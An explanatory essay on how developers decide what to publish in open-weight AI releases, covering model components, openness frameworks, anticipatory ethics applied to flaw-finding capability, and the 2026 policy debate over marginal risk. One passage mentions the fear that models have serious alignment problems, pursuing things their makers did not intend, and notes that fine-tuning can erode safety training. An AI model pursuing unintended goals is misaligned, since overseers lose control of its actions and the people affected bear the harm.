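# Release decisions for open-weight AI models: which parts to release and how to decide

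## What does an open-weight release contain, and what are the choices?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, modify it and share copies. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models.

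A developer that publishes a model's weights still has to decide which other components to release, including the data, the training code, earlier and more specialised versions of the model, and the software around it. Two releases labelled "open" can differ in nearly every component except the weights.

### From raw data to a finished product

To build a language model such as Moonshot's Kimi or Meta's Muse Spark, a developer first collects web pages, books, program code, and often images and sound. The developer then filters this data and splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The data for a large model contains trillions of tokens, according to a 2024 study of open model weights by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency.

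The next step is pretraining. The model predicts the next token in many passages of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The result is the base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. Developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or to refuse them.

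Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and in training environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can score, such as fixing a bug in a program. Developers also teach the model to refuse some requests at this stage. They can post-train the same model more than once. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. The recipe consists of the code, the settings, the training environments, and the proportions in which the developer mixed the data.

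Anyone with the weights can train the model further on a smaller set of data, such as medical notes or text in a minority language. The result is called a fine-tune. Its maker can save either a whole new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only when added to the original model.

A model alone can only turn inputs into outputs. To repair a program or book a flight, it needs agent software, which gives it tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. The application is the product that customers see, with its interface, accounts and logs. It often includes a guard model, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs for harmful content. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an example of these parts working together, in which the company's coding tool, Muse Code, ran on the open model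 to fix bugs and add features in a phone app.

| Component | What it is | What its holder can do with it | Do leading open-weight developers publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, code, images and labels used at any stage of training | Look for bias, private material or contaminated tests; train another model | Rarely |
| Recipe | Code, settings, data mixture and training environments | Repeat or improve the training, given data and computing power | In part, mostly as descriptions in technical reports |
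| Base model | Weights after pretraining | Build an assistant with different habits and rules | Sometimes |
| Post-trained model | Weights after instruction and safety training | Run, study, alter and redistribute a working assistant | Yes; this is the usual release |
| Fine-tunes and adapters | Specialised versions, whole or as add-on files | Use a special skill without training for it | Sometimes; outsiders publish many more |
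| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and produces output | Run the model as its developer does | Usually |
| Documentation and test results | Model card, technical report, scores | Judge what the model is fit for | Usually, in varying detail |
| Agent software | Tools, memory and control of many-step work | Set the model to work on long tasks | Varies |
| Guard model | A separate screening model | Filter harmful content in one's own product | Sometimes, as a separate download |
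| Application | The finished product | Use the model without technical skill | Rarely; the developer runs it as a service |

White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, observed that data is the component developers most often hold back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still found that most developers who publish weights release neither the datasets nor the training code. Muse Spark Open fits this pattern. Meta published the weights and code that makes the model run faster on common chips, and pointed to tools for tuning it, but its announcement offers no training data. Meta also gave the open version extra safety training, because whoever downloads it may run it without any filter. In the model card, quoted by Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Meta recommends that deployers add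 guardrails suited to their particular use.

### From hosted access to full openness

Publishing the weights is one of several options for giving access to a model. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model, as with Google's Flamingo. Hosted access lets people use a model through a particular app or website, as with the image generator Midjourney v7. At the next level, customers' own programs send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model that still runs on the developer's computers. Anthropic offered Claude 4 this way. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The customer then gets an altered model without holding its weights.

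At all these levels the developer can monitor requests, block them, close an account or switch the model off. The developer loses these controls once people can download the weights, so the step to open weights is the largest on the scale. Bengio and colleagues place Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 at the open-weights level. At the two levels beyond it, the developer publishes the weights, data and code, either with restrictions on their use, as the research collaboration BigScience did with its language model BLOOM, or without restrictions.

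The NTIA named three consequences of releasing a model's weights. People can customise the model, for example by adding a language or removing the safeguards, with far less money and skill than it takes to train one. The developer can no longer control users or see what they do. And users can run the model on their own hardware, which lets a hospital avoid sending patient records to an outside company but also hides misuse.

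A single scale of openness works well up to the release of weights but poorly beyond that point. A developer can publish weights but hide the data, or document everything but allow no downloads. It can also open a base model and keep the product it builds from that model closed. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, therefore argue that policymakers should use a matrix in which data, model artifacts, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure each have their own degree of openness. The matrix is also more useful than a single scale for a developer planning a release, who has to decide about each component separately.

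### Why publication is final

A developer that withholds weights today can publish them next year, roughly as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2 and released it nine months later. A developer cannot recall weights it has already published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers, but anyone who has kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI published Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so there was no central copy to delete. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open model, because its publisher can only offer a new version and hope that people install it, whereas the operator of a closed model can repair a flaw for every user at once.

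This used to be slightly less of a problem for large models. The NTIA pointed out that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent legal demands to take a model down. That is still true of the biggest models, but it offers less protection than it did in 2024. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (individual weights), and Meta reports that it runs on two Apple desktop computers.

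Withholding weights can also fail, because thieves or insiders can copy them. Bengio and colleagues doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers, although they knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Even so, a developer that waits can still choose to release or withhold the weights, while a release can't be reversed. This is the main reason some developers widen access in steps, a practice known as staged release.

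### Three ways of classifying openness

Several groups have tried to say exactly what "open" should mean. White and colleagues, writing from the Linux Foundation and several universities and research groups, built the Model Openness Framework around two separate ideas. Completeness is how many components a developer publishes. Openness is whether each comes under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The framework then ranks releases in three classes:

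- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture (the design of the network), the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

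A release must have every required component to qualify for a class, and a restrictive licence on the weights keeps it out of all three. Muse Spark Open, whose licence includes an acceptable-use policy, would not qualify for any class, whatever else Meta published. BLOOM is near the top of the scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but its licence also rules it out. The one exception is for data, much of which is under other people's copyright, so White and colleagues accept datasets in Class I under any licence or none. Developers grade their own releases, and the framework relies on outsiders to dispute false claims.

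The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets one threshold instead of three. Under its Open Source AI Definition 1.0, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system. They must also have what they need to modify it properly, which means the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data itself. The organisation's explainer on open weights is stricter, listing the dataset as something to release wherever the law allows and accepting full details of its composition where the law does not. Under either version, a model can count as Open Source AI without reaching Class I. The organisation considers open weights alone insufficient because outsiders cannot reproduce the training or find out where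 a bias came from.

The Columbia Convening, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in February 2024 with more than 40 researchers and practitioners, took another approach. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) draws on their discussions to map the parts of an AI system, without grades or a pass mark. The model consists of datasets, code and weights. The system includes the model, the computing infrastructure beneath it and the product built on top. Documentation, licensing and safeguards apply to every part. Basdevant and colleagues treat safety measures as belonging to the system more than to the model, because a model has no information about who is using it or for what purpose. A chatbot, for example, may include a content filter and usage logs as well as a model, and a developer can open the model without the rest of the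 system, or the reverse.

The Model Openness Framework measures how complete a freely licensed release is, the Open Source AI Definition tests whether users have certain freedoms, and the Columbia map shows which parts of a system are open. None of them assesses whether a developer should release a model. White and colleagues explicitly put AI safety outside their scope. A model that gave expert help with biological weapons could earn Class I, while a harmless translation model would get no class if its licence had one disqualifying clause. Judging a release requires other information, starting with its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools.

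### Who publishes weights in late 2026, and how far behind they are

Publishing weights is common. Of the 96 models that the analyst firm RedMonk was tracking when it published *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, 51% were open in some form. The strongest open models were nearly all Chinese, while American companies mostly published smaller models that run on local hardware. That changed somewhat in the autumn. Lambert estimated in October that without Muse Spark Open and the American company Reflection's first model, Beam, the best Western open-weight model would have ranked below more than 20 Chinese ones. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released a stronger American model, Ergo.

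How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored each leading open model on a combined index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found an average lag of four months for early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months in October.

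The measured gap between open and closed models depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Amazon's own figures for Ergo show a similar pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but trailed it by 58.6 to 85.3 on a set of software tasks from Amazon's businesses that the company kept out of training. Developers can tune their models towards well-known tests, knowingly or not, which probably explains some of the difference. Three months is thus the low end of the estimates and, as Raschka notes, leaves out whatever closed developers have built but not released.

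A developer's last release is also a weak guide to its next. OpenAI eventually opened GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and published weights again with gpt-oss in 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on tighter terms than K2. Alibaba loosened its terms for part of its Qwen 3.8-Max line, putting a small version under a standard open-source licence and the largest under commercial restrictions. Timing varies too. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed the Chinese pattern. Moonshot offered it through its API from 23 October and, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, promised that day to release the weights by 4 November, which it did on that date.

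Meta has changed its approach to releasing weights most often. It built its reputation in open models on the Llama series but never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest Llama model. In spring 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model "not suitable for open sourcing". By October it had unveiled a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and within days it published Muse Spark's weights.

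## How can a general capability be judged before its uses are known?

When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark in October 2026, most of their eventual uses had not happened yet. Before any release, a developer can test whether its model writes good code, but it cannot observe how other people will later use that skill, whether in products or crimes. The difficulty is greatest with a general capability, an ability that serves many purposes, good and bad, not all of them known in advance. For example, people need to find flaws in software both to repair programs and to break into them.

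Other technologies have raised the same difficulty. In *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017), the philosopher of technology Philip Brey distinguishes stand-alone from enabling technologies. Stand-alone technologies, such as the escalator or penicillin, yield particular products, often for a single field. Enabling technologies, such as the steam engine or the integrated circuit, combine with many others and are used across the economy, so their ethical problems are harder to list in advance. A general capability in a language model is much more like an enabling technology.

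*The Ethics of Disruptive Technologies* (Hopster, 2022) restates a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology's direction while it is young, but they cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is hard to change. Most technologies take years to get from the first stage to the second, but open weights take a day, because evidence about their use starts to arrive only after the developer has lost control of them.

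### Anticipatory technology ethics

Brey's *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012) presents a method, anticipatory technology ethics, for judging technologies that are still in research or have only just reached the market. Brey sees two ways to deal with uncertainty about their future. The generic approach considers only features that nearly every version of a technology will share. People knew early on, for instance, that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste, whatever the reactor design. The forecasting approach involves predicting devices and uses, such as nanoparticles that deliver drugs inside the body, and then examining those. The generic approach is reliable but finds few issues, while forecasting finds many more, some of which will never arise. Brey relies mainly on forecasting but includes generic issues in the analysis.

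An earlier method, by Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding, used scenarios to predict which moral controversies a technology would cause and how people would settle them. Brey objects to this approach because people can miss a serious issue when the technology is hard to understand, and a loud controversy can rest on a mistake. A company planning a release could easily focus on likely controversies too, since it has commercial reasons to worry about embarrassing headlines whether or not they concern the worst harms.

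The analysis proceeds at three levels:

- **Technology level.** A technology is a collection of related techniques. Nuclear technology consists of the techniques for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. The waste problem belongs here, and so does the old argument about whether anyone should have developed the technology at all, given that it could lead to a bomb.
- **Artifact level.** Artifacts are the things and procedures that people make with the techniques. Brey's nuclear examples include reactors, bombs, smoke detectors and the irradiation of food.
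- **Application level.** An application, for Brey, is a particular use of an artifact or a particular way of setting it up. A power plant is an artifact. Running one without regard to the neighbours' concerns about pollution and noise is a problem at the application level.

In a companion paper, *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (2012), Brey describes what to look for at each level. A technology or artifact may be controversial in itself, as manipulating DNA is for some people. It may have consequences that follow from almost any use, like the exhaust of a petrol car. Or it may carry a specific risk, as a smartphone does when its maker can track the owner. At the application level, the ethicist considers whether the purpose is acceptable, what side effects users may suffer, and whose rights the use may violate.

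A more general issue is not necessarily more serious. Brey thinks the ethical problems of nuclear technology as such probably matter less than those of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Similarly, knowing only that AI models can find software flaws does little to help decide whether to publish a given model.

Each level also calls for different sources. For the technology level, Brey would ask engineers, who know which techniques exist and which are coming. This may trust engineers too much, since Brey's 2017 chapter cites the ethicist Federica Lucivero's warning that scientists and engineers tend to promote hopeful visions that help them sell their ideas. Artifacts and applications require forecasting. For these, Brey starts from existing studies and then consults a wider group, including marketing experts and historians and sociologists of technology. Science fiction can also supply ideas,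 provided that someone checks whether they are feasible. A thorough forecast would consider different users, surroundings and patterns of use in each field, such as healthcare, transport and defence. It would also consider how the technology might combine with others, and which products would have both buyers and a steady supply.

The ethical analysis then has two stages. In the first, identification, the ethicist compares the forecasts with a checklist of harms, rights, questions of justice and contributions to well-being. Each value must first be defined as a condition that someone can check. Brey, for example, defines information privacy as people's right to control access to information about themselves, so the ethicist can find out whether a planned system would give them that control. In the second stage, evaluation, the ethicist considers how important each issue is, how likely it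 is to become significant, and where values conflict.

The stages that follow are optional. Design feedback means changing the technology in response to the findings. Responsibility assignment determines which problems designers, sellers, users or public authorities are responsible for. In the governance stage, the ethicist makes recommendations to policymakers. Design feedback is hardly optional for a developer deciding on a release, because choosing which components to publish is a design decision.

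Hopster adds a fourth level, society, for changes in institutions and shared habits. Smartphones changed how people communicate, and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) are weakening trust in what people see online. Such changes often come from several technologies acting together, so an assessment of any one of them may miss the change. Hopster considers foresight most useful for technologies and artifacts, and extremely difficult for society.

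### Fitting the levels to a model's components

Applying Brey's levels to the components of a model is an interpretation, since he did not write about model releases. The closest precedent is *Ethical Analysis of AI and Robotics Technologies*, a 2019 report by Jansen, Brey and colleagues for the EU-funded SIENNA project. They placed algorithms and machine learning at the technology level, and products such as computer vision and language-processing systems at the artifact level. The application level covered fields such as healthcare, policing and defence. They were analysing AI as a whole over the following twenty years, so they did not need to decide where one model's weights or training code belonged.

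| Level | Closest counterpart in a release | What the developer needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Training methods, the recipe and the data behind it | What other people's models would gain |
| Artifact | Weights, fine-tunes, adapters, agent software, guard models, the finished product | What each can do, as published and after changes |
| Application | A model set up with particular instructions, tools and permissions | Who would use it, on whose systems, and with whose consent |
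| Society | No single component | How many uses together would change institutions |

The word "application" has two meanings here. In a release, it means the finished product, which is an artifact under Brey's definitions. A bank's use of that product to answer customers belongs at Brey's application level.

The training recipe is a borderline case. Brey counts procedures as artifacts, and a recipe is a procedure for producing a model. But Jansen and colleagues reserve the artifact level for products and procedures meant for use outside the technical field. A recipe is mostly useful to other AI developers, so it belongs at the technology level.

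Model weights are harder to classify as either an artifact or a technology. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes these large general-purpose models as technical artifacts, and they meet Brey's definition of one. But it also discusses their "adaptive derivatives", the many specialised systems that people make from them. Unlike a smoke detector, a set of weights can become a medical assistant, a translator or a tool for fraud, and in that respect it resembles a technology. Brey allows for some overlap, noting that technologies defined by the thing people aim to build, such as fuel cells, belong to both levels.

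He is also unsure whether an industrial robot is a subtype of service robot or just a service robot used in industry, and suggests that the answer may depend on whether its makers designed it differently. The same test can be used to classify most of what people do with weights. A fine-tuned model has different weights, so it counts as a new artifact. Written instructions that make a model act as a legal assistant don't change the weights, so they are a configuration and belong at the application level.

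Other technologies raise similar difficulties. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) tried Brey's method on climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, and found the boundaries between his three levels too vague for a standard analysis. They replaced them with five: families of technologies, technologies, techniques, applications and use cases. The finer scale helps little with weights, because the same weights are both a usable artifact and raw material for other developers. A more practical remedy is to assess them twice, once for what they do as published and once for what others could make from them. The first assessment alone would miss the changes that many users will make.

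Evaluators of AI already use a similar scheme. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) describes three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. To judge the risk of misinformation, for instance, an evaluator would test whether the system produces false statements, then study the people who use it, then consider the effects on society. These layers correspond roughly to the artifact, application and society levels, but none corresponds to the technology level, where the recipe belongs. This omission makes sense for evaluating a finished system, but it would give a developer little guidance on whether to publish the system's training code.

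### One capability at every level: finding software flaws

Brey's worked example is Ambient Intelligence, meaning rooms and devices that sense people and respond to them. At the technology level, he draws on an earlier analysis of features that threaten privacy in any such system, including the invisibility of its devices. At the artifact level, he considers a device that can recognise emotions. At the application level, he imagines a device that asks a young child for consent the child cannot give. The ability to find software flaws can be analysed at the same three levels.

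A software flaw is a mistake in a program, and some flaws let an outsider read private files or take over the machine. Security is the main value at stake. Following Brey, an evaluator might state it as a condition that can be checked: the people who depend on a program get a repair before anyone exploits the flaw.

A successful search for software flaws shows where a flaw is and what is wrong. Maintainers need this information to write a repair, and intruders need it to write an attack, so the technique inherently has both uses. Defenders have more work to do, because they must deal with every flaw and then persuade users to install the repairs, while an intruder needs only one usable flaw. Once a model can do the search, repeating it on a thousand other programs takes only computing time.

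These findings matter when deciding whether to release the recipe and the training data. A model probably picks up much of the skill from ordinary programming tasks, such as fixing bugs, so a developer that trains a good coding model will also get some ability to find flaws. Whether the developer can remove that ability later without harming the model's other abilities is a separate technical question. However, publishing a training environment that rewards working attacks could spread the skill well beyond the model it was built for, because other developers could use the environment to train their own models, including stronger ones that do not exist yet.

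"Finding flaws" covers several tasks that take different skills: noticing a suspicious line of code, proving that it is exploitable, writing the attack and writing the repair. A model may be good at one and poor at another, so a single cybersecurity score can hide the difference that matters most to defenders.

An assessment of the weights should give little credit for refusals, because users can train them away. A model fine-tuned for security work saves both attackers and defenders from doing the specialised training themselves. Agent software can matter just as much, because it lets a model go through an entire code base, run the program, test hypotheses and try again for hours. If evaluators find that a model is dangerous only with such software, the finding matters first for the decision to release the software. It also matters for the decision to release the weights if outsiders could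 write equally good agent software.

At the application level, the weights and agent software stay the same and only the user changes. A company might scan its own program before selling it, a volunteer might scan a free program that thousands of businesses rely on, a security firm might test a client's network under contract, and a criminal might test a hospital's network without permission. The technical steps may be almost identical in all four cases. The cases differ in permission and purpose, which the model cannot verify.

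People can also cause harm without intending to. The company may trust a clean result and ship a flaw the model missed. The volunteer may announce a flaw and expose a clinic whose old equipment no longer receives fixes.

Most of these findings concern the finished product. A developer that runs the product as a service can, besides using its usual controls, ask customers to prove that they own the code. One that plans to publish the weights can only offer advice in the documentation, or change or withhold the weights because of misuse it foresees. So with an open release, the developer usually has to address application-level problems when deciding what to do with the artifact itself.

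At the level of society, the question is whether repairs would generally arrive before attacks. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar writes that even fairly ordinary AI could decisively shift the balance between cyberattack and defence. The direction of that shift depends on how quickly thousands of organisations install updates and on what other models can already do. Open-weight models lag in cybersecurity, so defenders with access to the best closed models may have had about half a year to look for flaws first, though they may not have used it. These findings bear more on when to release a model than on whether to release any one component.

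Because consequences are so hard to foresee at this level, Hopster recommends treating a new technology's introduction as a social experiment, with ethicists and regulators involved throughout. Ibo van de Poel has developed this idea into thirteen conditions, which, as Brey reports them, include containing hazards as far as reasonably possible. The approach also calls for introducing the technology in small steps so that people can learn from each one. Hosted access suits this approach well, but publishing weights does not, because the developer cannot end the experiment if the results are bad.

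In the evaluation stage, the developer would then have to weigh the benefit to the volunteer, who gains a security check that was previously out of reach, against the risk to the clinic, which gains nothing and may lose a great deal. In the design feedback stage, the developer might decide to leave out the environment that rewards attacks, or to warn the maintainers of widely used programs before publishing. Brey's method would help the developer find such options and argue about them, but it doesn't provide a threshold at which the risk becomes too high, as numerical risk tests try to do.

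### Objections to judging in advance

Brey conceded in 2017 that forecasts had often been completely wrong about how people would develop and use new technologies, and that nobody had yet tested the current forecasting methods thoroughly. Lazar considers two predictions about computing too simple. Early writers about the internet expected it to shut people inside filter bubbles, where they would meet only views they shared. More recently, some expected AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions by itself.

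He blames such mistakes largely on technological determinism, the belief that one can predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. A developer would make this mistake if it concluded from a high score on a flaw-finding test that a release must cause a wave of break-ins, or from a low score that it will cause none. Treating the release as inevitable is a related error. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* rejects that view, arguing that technology "is not like gravity" because people choose what to build and deploy, and can choose not to.

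Lazar would limit speculation by confining anticipatory ethics to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within that range, ethicists can ask what hazards and opportunities would follow if plausible extensions of today's systems gained a certain ability while institutions stayed roughly as they are. They need not predict how everything will turn out. A feature of the technology then makes some outcomes more likely without making any of them certain. In the software example, ethicists could replace the speculative prediction "this release will cripple hospitals" with a conditional claim that engineers and hospital managers can check: if a model can write working attacks for old medical equipment, hospitals that cannot update that equipment will be exposed.

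The forecasting horizon only partly suits a release decision. Published weights last as long as anyone keeps a copy, and people will keep improving the agent software and training methods they combine with them, so a forecast based on the tools available at publication will miss some later uses. But stronger models usually overtake a published one within months, after which the old weights add little to what people can do. The period in which a release has most of its effect may therefore be short enough to forecast. Brey considers foresight more reliable over one to five years than over thirty. This argument depends on other developers continuing to publish stronger models, and it fails if a release can do lasting damage in its first months.

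Lazar also thinks that anticipation has worked before. Researchers warned early that machine learning could discriminate against minorities when institutions used it to make decisions about people, and the harm so far has been smaller than their papers might have suggested. He credits the warnings, which led to better methods and kept some biased systems out of use. That is plausible, but the fears may instead have been exaggerated, and Lazar offers no measurement that would separate the two explanations. His more general argument is stronger: anticipation is most worthwhile where progress is fast, deployment can follow research quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can still influence them. All of these conditions hold before an open-weight release, but the developer loses most of its influence afterwards.

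Some critics object on moral grounds that speculation about powerful AI helps the companies selling it and distracts from existing harms. Lazar replies that describing what an ability would do if a model had it is hardly advertising, and that people can care about one problem without caring less about another. His reply works better for independent ethicists than for developers, because a company that calls its own model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how good the model is. This is one reason to involve outsiders in the assessment.

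Checklists have a different weakness, which is that they contain only what their writers thought of. Brey accepts this and gives the example of rights for robots, which most lists would omit. He recommends also searching the ethics literature and consulting the people affected. Umbrello and colleagues found that Brey's method relied too heavily on experts and focused on harms at the expense of benefits. For open weights, a list of only harms would always favour withholding, because it would leave out benefits such as the volunteer's free security check.

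They also object to Brey's interest in how likely each consequence is, since estimates of likelihood depend on who makes them and why. They prefer to compare several plausible futures. This is good advice early on, when the aim is to notice issues. It is harder to follow when the developer has to decide, because an unlikely catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance can both be plausible but should not be treated alike.

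More testing will reduce some of the uncertainty but not all of it. Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, compare building a scenario to building a statistical model of society, and borrow three terms from statistics. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information that someone could obtain, such as how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar code or how long hospitals take to install a repair. Ontological uncertainty comes from failing to consider something at all. A team that thinks only about office computers will not foresee attacks on water pumps, however carefully it tests the model on office software. People from other fields can reduce this uncertainty by pointing out what is missing. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether a criminal or a maintainer happens to examine a certain line of code first, and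 no research before the release can remove it.

Developers usually respond to doubt by running more evaluations of their models, which mainly reduces epistemic uncertainty. For a general capability, the larger uncertainty is often ontological, because nobody has listed all the uses. Nanayakkara and colleagues also question whether the people who build a technology should be the ones to imagine its consequences, since they have an incentive to expect good ones. They suggest leaving this work to specialists who understand both the technology and the society it will enter, or at least having the builders share it with them.

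## What should decide whether the weights are released?

AI companies disagree about how to weigh the benefits of open weights against the harms, and they argued about it publicly in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and about twenty other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI also signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed.

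Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position a few days later. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban, and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The letter's signers concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and, for some uses, strengthen competition. But the signers want protections tied to already demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants developers to look for dangers before they publish. They also disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers.

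### The benefits and their limits

The signers' case is mostly economic. Open weights let a start-up or a hospital build on an advanced model without training one, paying a leading developer for every task, or depending on a single supplier. Thinking Machines, an American company that had just published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, makes a more political argument in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It argues that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to change the model themselves. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

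Releasing the weights also benefits researchers. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that scientists working with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Most of the studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights. Developers of closed models also regularly retire old ones, which makes it impossible to repeat an experiment exactly.

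*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) qualifies most of these benefits. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights. The developer of an open model usually sees little of how people use it, so it lacks the feedback that helps closed rivals improve. Open weights may increase competition among applications, but a few companies would still supply nearly all the chips.

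Kapoor and colleagues also expect customisation to make AI systems less alike, so that a single fault is less likely to affect them all. The AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai warn of the opposite effect in their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). When many applications rest on a few open base models, they write, all of them inherit the same flaws. Which effect is larger probably depends on how heavily users modify the base model.

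### The harms, and the argument about defence

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he considers open weights irrelevant to that. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue things their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in these respects because developers cannot easily guard, monitor or withdraw them.

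Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training without anyone intending it. They also note that users can remove the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated, which makes deepfakes and phishing messages harder to trace.

The signers reply that openness is a defence. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever happens, so defenders need comparable models, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company can. Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas producing and distributing a defence takes years. Thinking Machines regards the balance between attack and defence as uncertain in both cybersecurity and biology.

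The signers' argument is strongest where defenders can spread a remedy about as fast as attackers can spread the harm, which is sometimes possible with software but hardly ever with vaccines. Even in software, attackers may have the advantage for now. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that they do, at least in the short term. Developers therefore have to ask separately, for each kind of harm, whether openness helps defenders.

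Both sides of the debate over open weights have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports critics' argument that closed developers gain when regulators scrutinise their open competitors. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. These interests are a good reason to prefer evidence about particular models to general positions on openness.

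### Marginal risk in six steps

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models or other technologies. A model that tells people only what they could find in an encyclopaedia adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure, borrowing from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. For each kind of misuse, the assessor should:

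1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm in spite of those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps using open models themselves.
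6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two cases. One was fake sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had already been making such images with Photoshop for years, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000. But open image models let people with no skill produce pictures of a particular person, and many of these models run on a laptop. Social media platforms can remove the pictures they find, but not those that circulate on encrypted services. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that defending against it was hard.

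In the other case, the automated search for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders used the same tools, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search with open models.

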